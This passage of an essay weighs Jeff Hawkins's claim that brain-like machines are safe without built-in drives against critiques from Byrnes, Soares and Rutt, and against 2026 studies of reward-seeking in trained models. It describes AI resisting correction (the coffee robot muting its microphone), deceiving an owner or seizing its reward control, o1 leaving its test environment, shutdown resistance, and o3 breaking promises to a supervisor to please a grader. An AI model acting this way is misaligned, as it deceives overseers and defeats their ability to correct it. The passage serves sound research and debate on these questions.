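Rutt's own example, AlphaGo, shows why the differences matter. Rutt calls this Google DeepMind program, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, highly intelligent and probably not conscious. It still has a goal, since it chooses moves for their chance of leading to a win and counters whatever its opponent tries. Its designers chose that goal, as Rutt and Hawkins would expect, and it has no urge to play when nobody has started a game. But it works steadily against a human opponent even though, in Rutt's view, it probably isn't aware of anything. A lack of consciousness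 therefore doesn't guarantee safety. AlphaGo is harmless because it can only place stones on a board.

Hawkins called Rutt's distinction a good one, but his book takes a different view of consciousness. He has no doubt that machines built on the brain's principles will be conscious, because he thinks consciousness comes from learning a model of the world, continuously remembering its states and recalling them later. But he thinks they will lack the fear of death, which he attributes to the old brain. He would therefore feel no guilt about unplugging or even scrapping one, unless someone had deliberately given it fears and emotions. Hawkins bases his case for safety on the machines' lack of drives, so it would be unaffected if Rutt were wrong about which machines are conscious.

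Rutt had sounded more worried a year before the episode, when the podcaster Vance Crowe interviewed him about AI risk (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 231*, 2024). The first risk he listed was a superintelligence that enslaves or exterminates humanity. He expected human-level AI in perhaps 10 to 20 years, and said he had never heard a convincing account of how humanity would survive if it then redesigned itself into something vastly smarter within days.

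Crowe asked whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would be enough. Rutt said they would not work at all, since a superintelligence with a will of its own would rewrite its program. In his book, Hawkins wants any goals built on top of safety measures such as Asimov's first two laws, so it is odd that Rutt did not raise this objection when he spoke with Hawkins.

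His two positions are compatible, because in 2024 he assumed a machine with a will and in 2025 he said that somebody would have to put it there. Somebody might do so because of what Rutt described in the earlier interview as a "multipolar trap", in which rival companies or armies take risks that none of them wants because each expects the others to go ahead. That pressure makes it less reassuring that a machine would have a will only if somebody engineered it in.

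Even then, Rutt's greatest worry was "epistemic decay" rather than extermination, which Nate Soares would later warn about on his show. Rutt meant that conspiracy theories, false information and cheap machine-made text could leave people unable to judge where their society is going, while a system of government designed in 1787 fails to cope. This worry is much closer to Hawkins's view, since the harm comes from what people do with AI.

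### What Hawkins fears instead

Hawkins does worry that people will misuse AI for propaganda, political control and intelligent weapons sent out by the tens of thousands, and he recommends enforceable treaties like those on chemical weapons. But he is more afraid of the old brain in humans. In the past, one tribe could wipe out another without endangering the species. Now people have used the neocortex to create nuclear weapons and industries that change the climate, and the old brain's short-sighted drives still govern much of how they use them. Hawkins also sees a danger in the neocortex itself, because it can form false beliefs about anything a person cannot observe directly.

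His main example is world population, which grew from three billion in 1960 to nearly eight billion when he wrote. He blames old-brain urges and the genes they serve, and he praises birth control because it lets people have sex without having more children. The example supports him less than he thinks, because people do not always follow those urges. Women now have on average fewer than half as many children as in the early 1960s, and the population kept growing largely because fewer people died young.

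In the episode, Hawkins described a conflict between preserving human biology and preserving human knowledge. He thinks people can pursue both, but he cares more about knowledge, since human biology is probably confined to Earth, which will one day be uninhabitable. The book adds that knowledge has a direction, because physics moved from Newton to Einstein and will not move back, whereas genes only replicate. That is a reason to admire knowledge, but by Hawkins's own account, the wish to preserve it cannot come from a model of the world. He lists even curiosity among the functions of the old brain.

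One of his more modest proposals is to put satellites around the Sun that store an archive of human knowledge, regularly updated from something like Wikipedia, for whatever intelligent species comes next. Another is to put objects in orbit that dim the sunlight in an unnatural pattern, so that distant astronomers would learn that somebody had once lived here.

The most ambitious plan is to send intelligent machines to other stars, where they would spread human knowledge and add to it. They would have to work, repair themselves and copy themselves without human help. Hawkins admits that this will scare people who worry about machines taking over, though he thinks such machines may be too hard to build. Earlier in the book he says that intelligent machines pose no existential risk on their own unless they replicate and evolve, but his best hope for human knowledge requires machines that at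 least replicate.

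## Whether goals can arise without being designed in

In his 2021 review of *A Thousand Brains*, Steven Byrnes agreed with Hawkins that goals are separate from intelligence, and that engineers could build a machine on the principles of the neocortex without copying the rest of the brain. But he thought such a machine could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, because nobody knows how to give it the goals that people intend. Hawkins treats a machine's motives as a design choice, and Byrnes asks what code the designer would write to implement that choice.

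### The Judge

Byrnes starts with Hawkins's example, in which the neocortex suggests routes to food and the old brain vetoes the one with tigers. In a machine, one part would propose plans and another, which Byrnes calls the Judge, would score them. If the Judge were itself an intelligent learner, it would need a motive of its own, and the same problem would arise again. Byrnes therefore assumes that the Judge is a fairly simple program written by people.

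Suppose a robot has to build a colony on Mars. The colony needs an oxygen converter, the converter needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, which has run out. The robot has to think about lubricants, so the Judge has to score those thoughts even though it has no concept of a lubricant. Byrnes proposes letting scores spread backwards from the goal. The Judge starts with a high score for the finished colony. When the learning part infers that a converter would help, the Judge stores a high score for the pattern of activity that represents the converter. It then does the same for the gear and then the lubricant. Byrnes thinks the human brain does something similar, partly in the basal ganglia, which are deep structures that help select actions.

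This design can go wrong because of the rule that people write. A company might let a machine run its business and tell it to treat a higher share price as good and a lower one as bad. The results might be excellent until the machine became clever enough to tamper with the stock exchange's computers. Researchers call this problem outer misalignment, and Byrnes expects some of it in any rule simple enough for the Judge to apply.

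The learned scores can also drift from the rule, a problem called inner misalignment. The Judge may keep giving a high score to something it would reject if it had information about the consequences. Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, whose book explains how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and recommends doing so. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins so cheerfully plans this without expecting similar trouble from a machine.

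Byrnes also posted the review on Numenta's own forum, where readers of the thread *My "Thousand Brains" book review* suggested better Judges. One pointed out that animals have many reward signals, which makes them harder to fool, so the business machine could lose points for lawsuits as well as gain them for the share price. Another assumed that the owner would have some way to reward and punish the robot. Byrnes thought this was worth considering and imagined a remote control with a "good" button. The robot might come to value the owner's approval, the owner pressing the button, or the button being pressed by any means. It would behave the same way in each case until it could deceive the owner or take the remote control. Byrnes knew of no way to tell in advance which of these the robot valued, short of a breakthrough in reading its internal states.

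### Coffee, then tea

Instrumental convergence, an idea usually credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is the main reason to think that a machine could resist new orders without anyone designing it to. Byrnes explains it with an example from another computer scientist, Stuart Russell. A robot has a single goal, to fetch coffee. Before it has done so, its owner comes over to ask for tea instead. The robot sees the owner coming, and its learning part predicts the results of two plans:

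- If it listens, its goal will change to tea and the coffee will never arrive.
- If it switches off its microphone, it will not hear the order and the coffee will arrive.

The Judge has to choose before the goal changes, so it scores both plans by whether they lead to coffee. The second plan scores higher, even though nobody gave the robot a goal of disobeying. Much the same reasoning applies to staying switched on or copying itself, which would help with almost any goal that takes time to reach.

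One reader on the forum objected that this robot has the wrong goal. The reader argued that a sensible designer would reward it for pleasing its owner, with coffee only as a means, so the request for tea would be useful information. Byrnes agreed that "do whatever my owner wants" has none of the obvious problems, and said that a good way to install that goal would be a giant leap forward. The coffee robot example therefore shows that a machine can resist correction without anyone intending it, but not that every goal would have this effect.

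Hawkins says goal misalignment requires two unlikely things: a machine that ignores later orders, and one that can defeat all attempts to stop it. The coffee robot makes the first less unlikely but not the second, because its owner can still unplug it. On the forum, a reader added that the security services would have equally capable machines to deal with a rogue one. Byrnes replied by asking the reader to imagine being an FBI programmer who had to write the Judge for the agency's machine.

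### Hawkins's answers to Sam Harris

In *The Future of Intelligence*, an episode of his podcast released on 9 July, Harris (2021) questioned Hawkins about AI risk and the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what people want. According to the blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Harris argued that the machines would compute so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand what was happening inside them, and that with such complexity there must be countless ways to stumble into danger.

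Hawkins replied that people with these fears don't understand what intelligence is and are thinking of how humans have treated animals and one another. He expects an intelligent machine to be more like a smart computer, and safe unless people put something bad in it. People could make bad cars too, he said, but they don't. The blogger answered that this relies on good habits, which societies can lose. Car makers also recall millions of vehicles a year for unintended faults, and Harris and Byrnes are worried about faults of that kind.

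In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, Hawkins said that Harris's word "intuition" was central to their disagreement, because he himself was talking about something he understood and was building. He argued that a copy of the neocortex would not give itself a desire to live, just as a computer can run all sorts of software but can never give itself another register, one of the small stores built into its processor.

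The comparison works for the learning procedure, which stays the same however much the machine learns. But the machine would learn the aims that worry Byrnes, so they would be more like software than like a register. Hawkins told Fridman that someone who builds a computer cannot predict what people will use it for. He also called building in goals and safeguards "a very interesting problem". Hawkins is confident because of the modelling part, which he knows in detail, while Byrnes's doubts are mostly about the rest of the machine.

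Hawkins's example of a safeguard is his car, which follows his directions until he is about to hit something and then brakes. Byrnes favours safeguards but doubts that this kind would be enough. Programmers could add a simple module that stops a robot from copying itself. Unlike a car, which never tries to defeat its own brakes, a robot with a reason to make copies would look for ways round the module, and it would understand the world far better than the module did. Byrnes concludes that the robot would have to want to keep the safeguard, which again requires somebody to install the right motive.

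### Nate Soares and Jim Rutt

In episode 327 of his show, *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, Rutt interviewed Soares, who disagrees with Hawkins far more than Byrnes does. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and had just published a book on the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In June 2025, four months after the Hawkins episode, Rutt had become chairman of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which aims to make a computer "wake up". He told Soares that if the institute did this wrong, the machine might develop its own goals and behave like a playground bully, only a thousand times worse, though in February he had found it reassuring that a machine would have a will only if somebody engineered it in.

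Soares uses "want" to describe a pattern of behaviour. He compares asking whether a machine wants something to asking whether submarines swim, since they move through water at speed whatever we call it. In this sense Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, wanted to keep its queen. It defended the queen against every threat unless it could gain more by sacrificing it, though nobody thinks it cared. Soares argues that a system must want things in this sense to be competent at hard tasks, because it has to keep steering towards the result when obstacles appear or when its first idea of the problem turns out to be wrong.

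Soares said that chatbots could do tasks that take a person thirty minutes but not thirty hours, and he linked this to their lack of steady wants. By late 2026, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If he is right, they should also have become more persistent in pursuing goals.

Soares's example of this persistence was o1, an OpenAI model trained on a great many maths problems. In a security test, the computer that o1 was supposed to break into had not started because of a set-up mistake. The model found a way out of the test environment, started the computer and got the answer from it. Soares thinks that o1 had learned from maths to keep trying and look for short cuts. But o1 came up with only the means to a goal that the testers had given it, so Hawkins could accept the whole story and still say that people supply the goals.

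Soares has a separate argument against that reply. Training a system to achieve something does not make that thing its goal. Evolution in effect trained people to pass on their genes, but people acquired a liking for sex and tasty food instead, and went on to invent birth control and biscuits. Similarly, a car trained to carry passengers safely might acquire tastes for certain turns and speeds that happened to go with good driving. Those tastes would be harmless in an ordinary car, but in a much more intelligent machine they could lead to behaviour that nobody had seen in training.

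Rutt answered by describing what he calls orchestration. Companies rarely use a language model on its own. They put it inside ordinary software that sends it a message, checks the reply, perhaps has a second model review it, and selects the next step. People can read this software, which contains the goal. Rutt asked whether any goals the model itself had would matter. This arrangement is much like Hawkins's design, with a language model in place of the artificial neocortex.

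Soares accepted this for current systems but expected it not to last. Companies build the surrounding software because the models cannot yet take the initiative, and they are spending heavily to change that. He said start-ups once sold chatbots specialised for particular jobs, until GPT-4 did those jobs better than any of them. Rutt partly agreed, but added that work in a company has its own structure and that a model would have to be very clever to find a better one. Orchestration gives less protection when it leaves more decisions to the model, so a program that asks for one paragraph at a time gives much more protection than one that tells the model to run a project for a week.

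Models have shown early signs of resisting being turned off. Soares sees this as the pursuit of a goal, whereas Rutt suggested that the models may only be repeating the kind of thing people have written.

Rutt still took the danger seriously. He had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He told Soares that as a young phone hacker, his real skill was talking people into doing things they were not supposed to do, and he had argued in 2009 that a clever enough computer could do the same. If so, it could get people to seize the world's resources for it, whereas Hawkins assumes it would have to seize them itself. Rutt rejected Soares's proposed treaty against superintelligence as unlikely to succeed, and suggested instead a "priesthood" with the power to cut off electricity to any large data centre it thought was doing something dangerous.

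### A model that only answers questions

One way to avoid these problems would be to build the model without the Judge. A reader on Numenta's forum imagined a slice of artificial cortex in a dish that does nothing but answer questions, such as whether it will rain next month. Another reader doubted that even this could work without some sort of drive, since answering is an action, and something has to choose it over the alternatives.

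Byrnes once liked the idea of a system that learns only to predict, but has become less enthusiastic. He thinks people have every thought partly because they expect it to be more rewarding than the alternatives. A system without reward could still answer questions whose answers come to mind at once. For harder ones, it would have to learn how to think, such as when to break a problem into parts or give up on a dead end, and prediction alone does not teach that. The prediction "I will now try a different approach" comes true whenever the system acts on it, so checking predictions cannot show whether the new approach was a good idea. Byrnes admits there may be some way to manage without reward. He also expects people to want robots that do things, whatever the merits of machines that only answer questions.

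Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is more hopeful. In 2025 he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system could help researchers. It could also guard other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. The plan resembles Hawkins's map that has no motives, but Hawkins also wants to send machines that act to Mars, while Bengio considers such machines dangerous enough to need a guard.

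Monty already does more than answer questions. According to the Thousand Brains Project's documentation, a goal in Monty is a message in the same format as its other messages, and it describes a state the system should bring about, such as a new sensor position. A learning module can receive a goal and break it into smaller goals for other modules. Hawkins told Rutt that somebody has to assign the task, but that person would not have to write the subgoals. A future Monty told to make coffee might work out that a cup has to go under the spout.

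Instrumental convergence is about subgoals of this kind. Monty's subgoals are harmless because it can do little with them and has no model of its owner or itself. The coffee robot would switch off its microphone only if it knew that the owner was about to speak and that hearing the order would change its goal. A good enough model of the world would include both facts.

### What reward does to trained models

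The best evidence on whether training creates unintended goals comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such programs behave outside their training, using more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

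For a language model, the score usually comes from an automated grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of the task. A model that pursues approval and one that pursues the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what the model believed about the grader.

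They made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

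grader gap = (% comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (% comprehensions when the grader dislikes them)

A model that always sided with the grader would have a gap of 100 points, and one that always sided with the other party would have a gap of −100.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. Over 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, the models' preference changed much less, so they had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

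Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. The researchers counted how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read the documents, so documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing made little difference. But documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%. The late version could keep a promise, and whether it did depended largely on what it had learned would score well.

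The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests. That version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number. It answered 4 after a stray block of text indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers.

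Hawkins could say that people put this tendency there by choosing to train with rewards, but they were trying to reward good work, and the model also learned to care what the grader thought of it. This resembles Byrnes's remote control example, in which the owner rewards one thing and the robot learns to value another. However, the strength of the trend varied from test to test, and the measure cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. A wish for good marks is also not the same as a drive to survive.

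Some researchers are now trying to explain mathematically why such traits spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait *z*:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

In biology, *w* is the number of offspring, and in training it is how strongly the process favours an answer. Suppose half of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants, and those answers have a weight of 0.6 while the others have 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average weight is 0.5, so the share of answers that involve guessing rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. This can happen without anyone rewarding guessing itself, as long as guessing tends to occur in answers that score well. Soubki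 and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely matched the changes in real language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) offers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during training, so that researchers can test explanations they have mostly only argued about. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one such explanation, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of programming test, while a trick for one kind doesn't help on another. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

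All this evidence comes from deep learning, so it bears only indirectly on a machine like Monty. In a language model, the same network stores the system's knowledge and determines its behavior, and reward changes both together. A learning module in Monty stores where each feature lies on a mug, and reward doesn't affect that. Højmark's results therefore do not show that Hawkins's map would develop goals. They are more relevant to the Judge that a robot on Mars would need. If engineers used rewards to teach the Judge which plans are good, the Price equation would apply to those plans, because it holds for anything that varies and undergoes selection.
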